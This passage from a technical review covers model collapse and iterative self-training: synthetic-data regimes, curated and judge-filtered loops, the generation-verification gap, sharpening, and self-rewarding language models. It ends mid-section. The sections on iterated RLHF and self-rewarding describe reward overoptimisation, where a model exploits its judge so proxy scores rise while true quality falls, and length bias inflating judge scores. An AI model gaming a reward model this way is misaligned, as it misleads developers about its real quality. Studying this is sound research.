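$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}.$$

With $n=100$, the variance falls to 98.6% of its original value after three generations and approaches a limit of 98.4%. If new data replace the old data instead, the variance goes to zero.

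To test whether the number of real examples matters more than their share, the group also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. The number alone, suitably transformed, explained 59% of the variance in test loss, while the share alone explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more than 1,024, adding synthetic examples almost always did harm, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. Each result comes from a single round of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure how the effect compounds over many rounds.

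### Fixed and fresh real data

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, had earlier studied image generators under three data regimes. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop adds a fixed set of real images, and the fresh data loop adds new real images in each generation. They concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, the quality or diversity of later models will progressively fall. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises the experiments as showing that only the fresh data loop avoided degradation.

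The augmentation loop and accumulation both keep the original data, but accumulation also keeps the older synthetic data. Gerstgrasser's group points out that almost all of the MAD experiments took a fixed number of images from the newest model and discarded the older synthetic ones. The real share of the data then stays constant instead of shrinking as it does under accumulation.

The regression model can be adapted to these regimes. Suppose half of each training set is real and half comes from the newest model, with $T$ points in each half. If the real half is always the same, the error settles at 1.33 times $E_1$, so later models are somewhat worse than the first. If the real half is fresh each time, the error settles at 0.67 times $E_1$, so later models are better. They improve because the synthetic half passes on some of what earlier models learned from real data that have since been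 discarded. Both outcomes broadly agree with the MAD results. The regression doesn't support the idea that a fixed real set can only postpone an endless decline.

The two groups disagree about one MAD experiment in which synthetic data did accumulate, which trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on a dataset of faces. Alemohammad's group took the results as evidence that fixed real data only delay an inevitable degradation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues see the same curve levelling off at a fairly low error. Running the experiment for more generations could help settle the disagreement.

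### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't generally prevent collapse. They also use linear regression, but the real data follow the weights $w_1$ and the synthetic data follow different weights $w_2=w_1+\delta$. A fixed share $p_2$ of the data is synthetic. With unlimited data the model ends up at the weighted average of the two, $w_1+p_2\delta$, so its error can't fall below

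$$p_2^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2,$$

again for independent inputs with variance 1. More data don't lower this floor. Only a vanishing synthetic share or better synthetic data would.

According to the paper's abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In the formula, that share ($p_2=0.01$) gives a floor of one ten-thousandth of the synthetic data's own error. If that error is 0.1, the floor is 0.00001. With ten inputs and $\sigma^2=1$, a model trained only on real data needs about a million points to get that low, so on a smaller dataset, 1% of such synthetic data would hardly be noticeable. With a share of 50%, the floor is 0.025, which a model trained on real data reaches with about 400 points.

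Their theory also predicts that synthetic data do more harm to larger models when the data clearly differ from real data. This pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than data points, but some harm remains.

This result is consistent with the bound for accumulation. In the regression with $d=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $T=111$, $E_1$ is 0.1. After 100 fits, the accumulating loop holds 11,100 points and has an error of 0.163. The same number of real points would give an error of about 0.0009. So the loop has avoided runaway error, but the 10,989 synthetic points have contributed nothing useful.

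### What counts as collapse

The accumulating regression counts as a collapse under some of the following definitions but not others. Gerstgrasser's group, in its theory, defines collapse as test error that grows without limit. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, define it as a change in scaling laws, the regular relationships between the amount of data and a model's performance. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls the problem "mitigated" when a loop levels off at worse performance than the first model's, and distinguishes this from preventing the decline altogether.

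| Definition of collapse | Does the accumulating loop collapse? |
|---|---|
| Test error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | No, it stays below 1.64 times the first error |
| Later models are worse than the first (*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*) | Yes, by up to 64% |
| More data stop helping (Dohmatob and colleagues) | Yes, from the second fit on |
| Rare content disappears (Shumailov and colleagues) | Not measurable in this model; in discrete data, original items stay in the pool |

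Much of the dispute is therefore about which comparison matters. Comparing each model with the first one can show whether later models are becoming useless, but anyone who plans to spend more on data to get a better model should compare that model with one trained on the same amount of real data.

### Errors that point in the same direction

One disagreement remains after the definitions are sorted out. The bound of $\pi^2/6$ assumes that each generation's error is random, so that errors partly cancel. If instead every model's outputs are off by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, replacement leads to a total error of $99b$ after 100 fits. Accumulation leads to $b(1/2+1/3+\dots+1/100)$, or about $4.2b$, and this error grows without limit as more fits are made. If half of every training set is real, the error never exceeds $b$. Accumulation therefore delays the harm from a systematic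 error but doesn't limit it, as a constant share of real data does.

Kazdan and colleagues found such a case in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump of width $h$ on each data point. Each new sample is a randomly chosen data point plus a random shift of about size $h$, so each generation blurs the data further. Under replacement, the variance grows by $h^2$ per generation. Under accumulation with a fixed $h$, it grows by only about $5.2h^2$ over 100 generations, but it never stops growing. Making the bumps narrower as the dataset grows solves the problem.

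Low-temperature sampling is another systematic error. With accumulation and unlimited samples, a Gaussian loop that samples at a temperature of 0.7 keeps 53% of its variance after ten generations, compared with less than 3% under replacement, but only 28% after 100 generations and 14% after 1,000. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of such distorted samplers, the loop eventually loses all the information in the original dataset, however large it was. The result still holds if a limited amount of outside data enters each round.

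The GPT-2 chain at a temperature of 0.3 showed no such damage under accumulation, but it ran for only four generations and was evaluated only on test loss. Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation keeps maximum-likelihood models close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also gives examples of models that violate some of these assumptions and collapse quickly, even though the original data remain in the training set.

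The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) is more pessimistic. It concludes that both fixed and fresh real data offer only temporary relief, mainly because high-quality real data are scarce, which makes the right balance hard to maintain. This worry about supply is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a loop with a steady supply of real data must fail.

### How little real data is enough

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reported new research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may keep AI models from degrading. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), a French news item on preventing collapse, cites a paper in *Physical Review Letters* as its source. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) derived a similar result for exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes coin flips and Gaussians.

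In their loop, each model trains on $M$ samples from its predecessor and $m$ samples from an outside source $q$. If $M$ is large, the model's parameters $\theta$ eventually follow the distribution

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

provided that this can be rescaled to sum to one. If it can't, the model collapses. With $m=0$ it always collapses, whereas a single outside data point per round can be enough to prevent this. Simulations over ten million rounds agreed with the formula.

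A loop can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Suppose a loop is learning the probability of heads for a fair coin and sees one real flip per round. According to the formula, the learned probability keeps changing, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To keep the typical error near 5 percentage points, the loop needs about 50 real flips per round. This holds whether the model adds 1,000 flips of its own or a million, since $M$ doesn't appear in the formula. However, $M$ does affect the time scale, which is roughly $M/m$ rounds, or 20 rounds in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Rare events need far more real data. With only one real sample per round, an outcome with a true probability of 0.1% would be practically absent almost all the time.

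Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than these models do. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a stricter condition for mixed loops, a task-dependent limit on how much of the data can safely be synthetic. For image generators, it recommends starting with a model close to human data and including a meaningful share of real images in every round. The two findings are compatible if large generators make systematic errors, which a single real example can't offset.

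*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the case where a model can't tell which data are real. Here, replay means that a generator's own outputs return as training examples, not that a developer reuses old real data. In the paper's game, an opponent secretly picks a language, which is a set of valid strings, and reveals them one by one. From some point on, the generator must produce only new valid strings. With replay, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

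If a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, it is still enough with replay. If the required number may differ between languages, replay makes some collections impossible that a generator could otherwise handle. Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output doesn't always work, because the generator may already have guessed valid strings and would then ignore them when the opponent presents them as true examples. The game assumes the worst possible order of examples and doesn't measure gradual decline, so it can't be used to predict how fast a real loop would deteriorate. It does suggest that keeping real data helps less when nobody has labelled them as real.

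### Restarting from the base model or continuing

A loop can also carry over the effects of earlier rounds through the model's weights. In each round, the developer can train a fresh copy of the base model or continue from the last round's weights. In *STaR* (2022), a method for teaching a model to reason, Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the base model each round to avoid overfitting. The newest model writes solutions, a filter keeps those with correct answers, and the developer trains the original base model on them. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues continues from the last round's weights instead.

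The starting weights make no difference when the developer solves a regression exactly, but they matter when training stops early, as it usually does with language models. Suppose the loop discards old data and each round moves the weights only halfway towards the best fit for the newest data. If the developer continues from the last weights, each round adds a quarter of $E_1$ to the error, so 100 rounds add about 25 times $E_1$. Continuing from the last weights works like a weak form of accumulation, because the weights still hold some of what the model learned from earlier data, but the total error still has no upper limit.

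If the developer restarts from the base model every time, the accumulated random error never exceeds a third of $E_1$. But each round keeps only half of what the previous model learned beyond the base model. Ten rounds later, less than 0.1% of what the first model learned from the real data remains. Restarting therefore requires a source of useful information in every round, such as retained real data or the answer key in *STaR*.

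There is little direct evidence on how this works in large models, apart from Liu and Han's short comparison, in which continuing and restarting gave similar results. Many experiments on data rules, including those by Gerstgrasser's group and by Shi and colleagues, start each model from scratch. They measure only effects passed on through the data, so their results can't be applied directly to a loop that keeps updating the same weights.

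## How selection compounds, and where its gains stop

The retraining loops described so far had no judge, and their sampling errors had no consistent direction. A judge pushes the loop in the same direction every round, so both its good judgements and its mistakes accumulate.

### One round and many rounds

Take the standard objective of reward minus divergence, with the current model $\pi_t$ as the reference. For a given prompt, the next model then maximises

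$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

To solve this, let $q(y)=\pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_t(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=q$. The best next model is therefore the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. If the judge stays fixed and each round measures the divergence from the previous round's model, the factors multiply:

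$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

If each round penalizes divergence from the previous model, ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty weight, even if every model stays close to its predecessor. If the developer instead penalizes divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$, the best solution is the same in every round, and extra rounds only bring the model closer to it.

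Filtering compounds in the same way. If a filter keeps answer $y$ with probability $w(y)$ and the next model imitates the kept answers, each round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $w(y)$, up to rescaling.

### A 5% bias

For two answers $a$ and $b$, each round multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. If the judge scores a flowery answer only 0.005 higher than a plain one and $\beta=0.1$, each round raises the odds of the flowery answer by about 5%. The odds rise by 16% in three rounds ($1.05^3$) and more than elevenfold in 50.

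Suppose that the same judge also doubles the odds of a correct answer each round, and that style and correctness are independent. If half of the first model's answers are correct and 10% are flowery, the shares change as follows.

| Rounds | Correct | Flowery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 56% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 94% |

After three rounds, accuracy has risen by 39 percentage points and the flowery style by about one. A test on a few hundred answers would probably miss the change in style. Most of that change comes after round ten, when accuracy has stopped rising. Real training follows these formulas only roughly, because the samples are finite and teaching a network to write one answer differently also changes others.

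### Loops on curated data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that a loop can follow this rule even if nobody calculates a reward. One of its examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users pick one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. In the paper's model, a user chooses picture $x_k$ out of $K$ with probability $e^{r(x_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, and the next generator is trained to imitate the chosen pictures.

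As $K$ grows, each round approaches the update above with $\beta=1$, so $t$ rounds of picking favourites amount to one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with $\beta=1/t$. RLHF trains a model to score highly on a model of human preferences. A small $K$ weakens the effect. With four pictures to choose from ($K=4$), no picture can become more than four times as likely in one round.

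Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. The guaranteed gain is large while rewards vary a lot and shrinks as they become alike. In the limit, the variance is zero and only outputs with the top reward are left. If several outputs share that reward, they keep their original proportions, but everything below it disappears, including outputs that were only slightly worse.

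The group tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward. This reward doesn't target a particular class, but the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

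When two thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Real data limit the good effects of selection as well as the bad ones. In the example above, if half of every training set comes from the original mixture of answers, the flowery share settles at 10.5%, far below 56%, but the share of correct answers also stops rising at 64%.

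Real data may not be enough if someone manipulates the curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also found a drift towards aeroplanes under ordinary curation, and then mixed real images with data that an attacker had curated. The real images pulled the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them didn't stop the attack.

These theorems assume unlimited samples. In the experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), loops that trained on a constant amount of reward-filtered data each round first improved and then got worse. Loops that used a growing amount mostly kept improving, and more smoothly, although some declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

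With finite samples, a filter also affects how quickly rare content disappears. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, retrained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for twelve generations, with 30,000 tokens in each. Without a filter, 20% of the rarer words were left in the training text, as sampling error alone would predict. Keeping a random half of the generated text made no difference. Keeping the text that a separate reference model scored as likely left only 2%. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% but made the model worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising 12-fold, compared with 8-fold without a filter.

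### What an imperfect judge does to the loop

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a judge has to be for a single round of training. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated labels is wrong, and the judge keeps correct examples with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $\phi(1-p)>\psi p$, which means

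$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

In the two-class problem the group analysed, with unlimited data, the next model learns whichever label is in the majority among the kept examples. It is therefore 100% accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and 0% accurate if it is above. A judge that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so it could produce a fully accurate model from a generator that is wrong 70% of the time.

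In experiments on harder tasks, the changes were gradual. A small transformer trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices got 20% of its answers within 1% of the truth. It often produced a good answer without ranking it first. When it listed 50 candidates, the best one was accurate 60% of the time, but the top-ranked one was accurate only 19% of the time. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated them, whereas filtering the answers perfectly nearly doubled accuracy.

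A stronger model isn't always a better judge. In one test on news summaries written by Llama 2, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than chance at selecting training examples. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model better than the original. Those selections came from a larger pool of articles than Llama 2 had trained on, so this loop did receive new material.

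Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed such a loop over many rounds. They used linear regression, where the true weights are $\theta^*$ and the judge has its own idea of them, $\theta_c$. The judge accepts a generated data point if its label is close enough to what $\theta_c$ would give, and the next model learns from the accepted points. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's weights and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. The paper proves that there are loops of this kind in which

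$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

If the number of accepted points grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to $\theta_c$, which the paper calls the judge's knowledge centre. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up. Later models gradually lose what the first model learned from real data.

A simplified version shows what this means for the error. Suppose each round moves the model exactly a fifth of the way towards $\theta_c$ without adding noise. If the first model is unbiased with squared error $E_0$, then after $k$ rounds the expected squared error is

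$$a^2E_0+(1-a)^2\|\theta_c-\theta^*\|^2,\qquad a=0.8^k.$$

The table gives this error as a multiple of $E_0$.

| Rounds | Perfect judge | Judge with a quarter of the model's error | Judge with the same error as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A judge that is no more accurate than the model still halves the error in three rounds, because averaging two independent estimates cancels part of their errors. Later rounds replace the model's estimate with the judge's, and the whole gain is lost. A three-round experiment would make this judge look useful because it would end before the loss appeared.

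Yi and colleagues ran a regression with a biased judge for 60 rounds, and the model converged to $\theta_c$ instead of the truth. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a second network, the judge, scored as most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. But the judge was also trained on all 60,000 digits, so much of the improvement came from information passed on through it. With judges trained on fewer digits, the generator's quality plateaued early or declined.

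In the language experiment, a model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. In each round, it trained on the one-eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. A biased judge is an unlikely explanation, because the judge and the test both measured overlap with the human-written summaries. A more likely explanation is that the model wrote only one summary per article, always choosing the most probable next word, so the judge could not choose between different summaries of the same article.

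### The generation-verification gap

A judge can only help if its selection is better than what the model already produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measure. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers. A judge $g$ gives each answer a weight $w_g(x,y)$, and $f[w_g]$ is the model's distribution after multiplying by these weights and rescaling. The generation-verification gap is

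$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f).$$

If a model is right half the time, and the judge keeps 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 10 percentage points. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The next model's gain is roughly the gap, minus whatever is lost in training.

The group sampled 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and had each model assess its own answers. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 reasoned about each answer before marking it right or wrong, its accuracy was 53% and the gap was 4.1 points. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, the smallest, had no gap. With some exceptions, models pretrained with more computing power had larger gaps relative to the room for improvement on each problem.

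The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models had a substantial gap on them. The largest Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles, and selecting among its own answers added 17 points.

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. When the models judged by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap nearly disappeared after one round.

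Accuracy alone overstated the first round's improvement. The two smaller models gained more than their initial gap, and the group traced the excess to the models learning the required answer format. Pass@k also rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models had become more reliable but had lost some correct answers they used to find occasionally.

### Why the gap closes, and what an outside checker changes

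For a single prompt, the gap can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance is over the model's own answers. It is zero if the answers are all equally good, if the judge gives them all the same weight, or if the weights have nothing to do with quality. Each round of training brings the loop closer to one of these conditions, because it removes the answers that the judge can tell apart from the rest.

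How soon this happens depends on whether the judge's mistakes repeat. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones. It might accept a random 30% each time, or it might always accept the same wrong answers and reject the others. The share of right answers is then:

| Rounds | Random mistakes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
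| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 83% | 59% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |

The gap starts at 29 points with both judges, so a single round can't distinguish them. When the judge repeats its mistakes, the gap closes after one round because the judge accepts everything that remains. The fast saturation in *Mind the Gap* looks more like the result of repeated mistakes, which would also explain the fall in pass@k.

Song and colleagues tested this by giving the 7-billion-parameter model a fixed outside judge. When answers were checked against the true ones, pass@k no longer fell for large $k$. It still fell when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, because the model settled on wrong answers that the larger model accepted. A stronger judge usually starts with a larger gap, which allows more improvement before the loop stops, but the loop still ends up with the errors that the judge misses.

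A checker with the right answers is more accurate than the model as long as the model makes any mistakes. But it can only select from what the model produces, so a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training. The checker also covers a limited set of problems, and gains on those may not carry over to others. An early example is ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues described in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). It works much like *STaR* but also covers programming problems, where a set of tests replaces the answer key. Performance on the training problems rose with each round, but most of the gain on new mathematics problems came in the first round, and performance on new programming problems fell in the second. Singh's group suspected overfitting to a small set of training problems.

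### Sharpening

Processing a model's outputs can't create information that the model doesn't have, so it may seem odd that self-judgement helps at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as sharpening, which moves probability onto answers the model already favours. Their main example uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, $r(y)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. Put into the update at the start of this section, this gives

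$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, every probability is squared and rescaled, so if two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69%. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens the probabilities of individual tokens in the same way, but here the sharpening applies to whole answers. The difference matters because a model's most likely answer can be hard to find one token at a time. Suppose the model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, or starts with "B" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Picking the likeliest token at each point produces an answer with a probability of 20%, while the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%.

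Training can make such an answer easy to reach, but the loop has to sample it first. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the method needs on the order of a thousand samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most likely token at each step.

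Sharpening, like majority voting, is limited by how often the model's most likely answer is right. If that answer is right on 60% of problems, complete sharpening brings both accuracy and pass@k to 60%, since the model now gives the same answer every time. On the other 40%, the model loses whatever chance it had of being right.

Selection compounds faster when the judge is updated each round. With $\beta=1$ and a judge frozen at the base model, an answer that starts at 60% probability reaches 84% after three rounds. If each round instead uses the newest model's log-probabilities as the reward, the exponent doubles every round and the same answer reaches 96% after three rounds.

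Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the updated version in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* and proved that the influence of the starting model's low confidence fades exponentially with the number of rounds. They present this as an explanation of why self-rewarding works. But their theorem on a single round defines failure as the model giving its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half. Success therefore requires only confidence, which a model can gain just as quickly in a wrong answer as in a right one.

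### Retraining the judge between rounds

A judge that learned from examples also becomes less reliable as the model changes. Its examples resemble what the model wrote before training, and the model's new outputs look less and less like them. Often the judge's scores keep rising while the quality of the outputs collapses, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls overoptimisation.

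Developers can respond by collecting new preferences on the latest model's outputs and retraining the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this for four rounds. In each round, a model with 410 million parameters went through 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with judges of 70 million parameters scoring its answers. A preference model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions to provide new training data for the judge.

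True reward, as measured by the large model, improved over the rounds, and the gap between it and the proxy reward narrowed. In the first round, true reward became negative once the KL divergence of the model being trained from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences if every round had restarted from the original model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation.

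The group also compared three ways of handling old preference data, which correspond to the replace, accumulate and subsample rules for training text. Accumulating all the data worked best. Averaging the old judges, or using them together, did no better than using only the newest one, although combinations of larger judges came close to matching accumulation.

Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, because each round then began without the previous round's exploits. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the judge had new data. Entropy had fallen during the long training, so even a better judge had less variety to select from. Starting from weights partway between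 the old and new models led to steady improvement on average but didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

Retraining the judge therefore works better as prevention than as repair. It also requires new labels from outside the loop, and here the large preference model provided 1,000 each round.

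## Why gains shrink when a model judges its own answers

When a model judges its own answers, each round of training also changes the judge, because the model uses the same weights to write and to grade. The judge gets no new labels from outside, so it improves only if learning to write better answers also makes the model better at grading them. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this, but they trained on the model's own preferences for only two rounds. Later experiments ran for four or five rounds, and in most of them the gains shrank or turned into losses.

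### The self-rewarding algorithm

Yuan's group started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has rankings but no written grades, so an initial fine-tuned model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the group kept the gradings that agreed with the human ranking. After supervised fine-tuning on both sets, the loop ran as in the earlier blue-sky example. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded them and learned from the best and worst through DPO. The grading instructions allowed up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A fixed model wrote the new prompts in the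 style of the seed data.

The wording of the grading instructions matters a great deal. Before any training on grading examples, the model agreed with human raters on the order of a pair of answers 65.1% of the time with these instructions, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point scale that described each score as a separate category.

The group also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, they saved a copy of the model being trained and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy. A round that had begun to make the model worse could therefore end early.

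### What two rounds changed

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

| | Seed training only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
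| Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate rose by about five points in each round, so by this measure the gains did not shrink. But answers became 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second, and language models tend to favour long answers when judging. Members of Yuan's group compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts followed the same trend as GPT-4's. The improvement was probably real, but its size is uncertain because people can favour longer answers too.

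The judge's progress is harder to establish. Training on the seed examples of grading raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, but the two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. The test seems to have had about 500 pairs of answers, which gives each figure a sampling error of nearly two points. The share of answers with full marks that people also ranked highest rose in the first round and slipped in the second.

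In mathematics and logical reasoning, the win rate did not improve. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Accuracy also fell a little each round on some tests with fixed answers, including GSM8K and a set of school science questions. They attributed this to the small number of reasoning tasks in the seed prompts. A model that judges itself can still improve at mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model graded individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers, and both its mathematics and its judging trended upward from the first model to the fourth.

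Yuan's group called its results preliminary because it had run only three iterations (the seed training and these two rounds) in a single setting.

### Four rounds with and without judge training

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) makes a controlled comparison between two versions of the loop. One version trained the model only on preferences between answers, while the other also trained it as a judge. Both started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each one eleven times.

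To train the judge, the researchers chose, for each prompt, the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared gradings of this answer two at a time and decided which was more accurate. It saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. The researchers then gave each grading a rating, similar to a chess rating, and used DPO to make the best-rated grading more likely and the worst-rated one less likely. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in rounds three and four they used only preferences between answers.

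Both versions also controlled answer length. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 2.8. With a tolerance of 10% of that gap, all answers scoring at least 4.6 count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the chosen answer. The longest answer scoring 3.0 or less becomes the rejected one. With this control, average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 stayed near 2,000 characters.

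The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

| Rounds | Without judge training | With judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Without judge training, the gains were 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points. They grew for three rounds and then almost vanished, so nobody could have predicted the stall from the first three. After three rounds, judge training had an advantage of only 0.6 points, and a comparison that stopped there would have made it look nearly useless. The advantage of four points appeared only in the last round, two rounds after judge training had ended. Each column comes from one training run, and a win rate near 35% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of up to 1.7 points. The comparison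 therefore supports judge training, but how much it helps remains uncertain.

### A judge that stops improving

The researchers suspected that gains from self-rewarding level off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They tested this by comparing the judges' verdicts with GPT-4's, always on answers from the original Llama 3.

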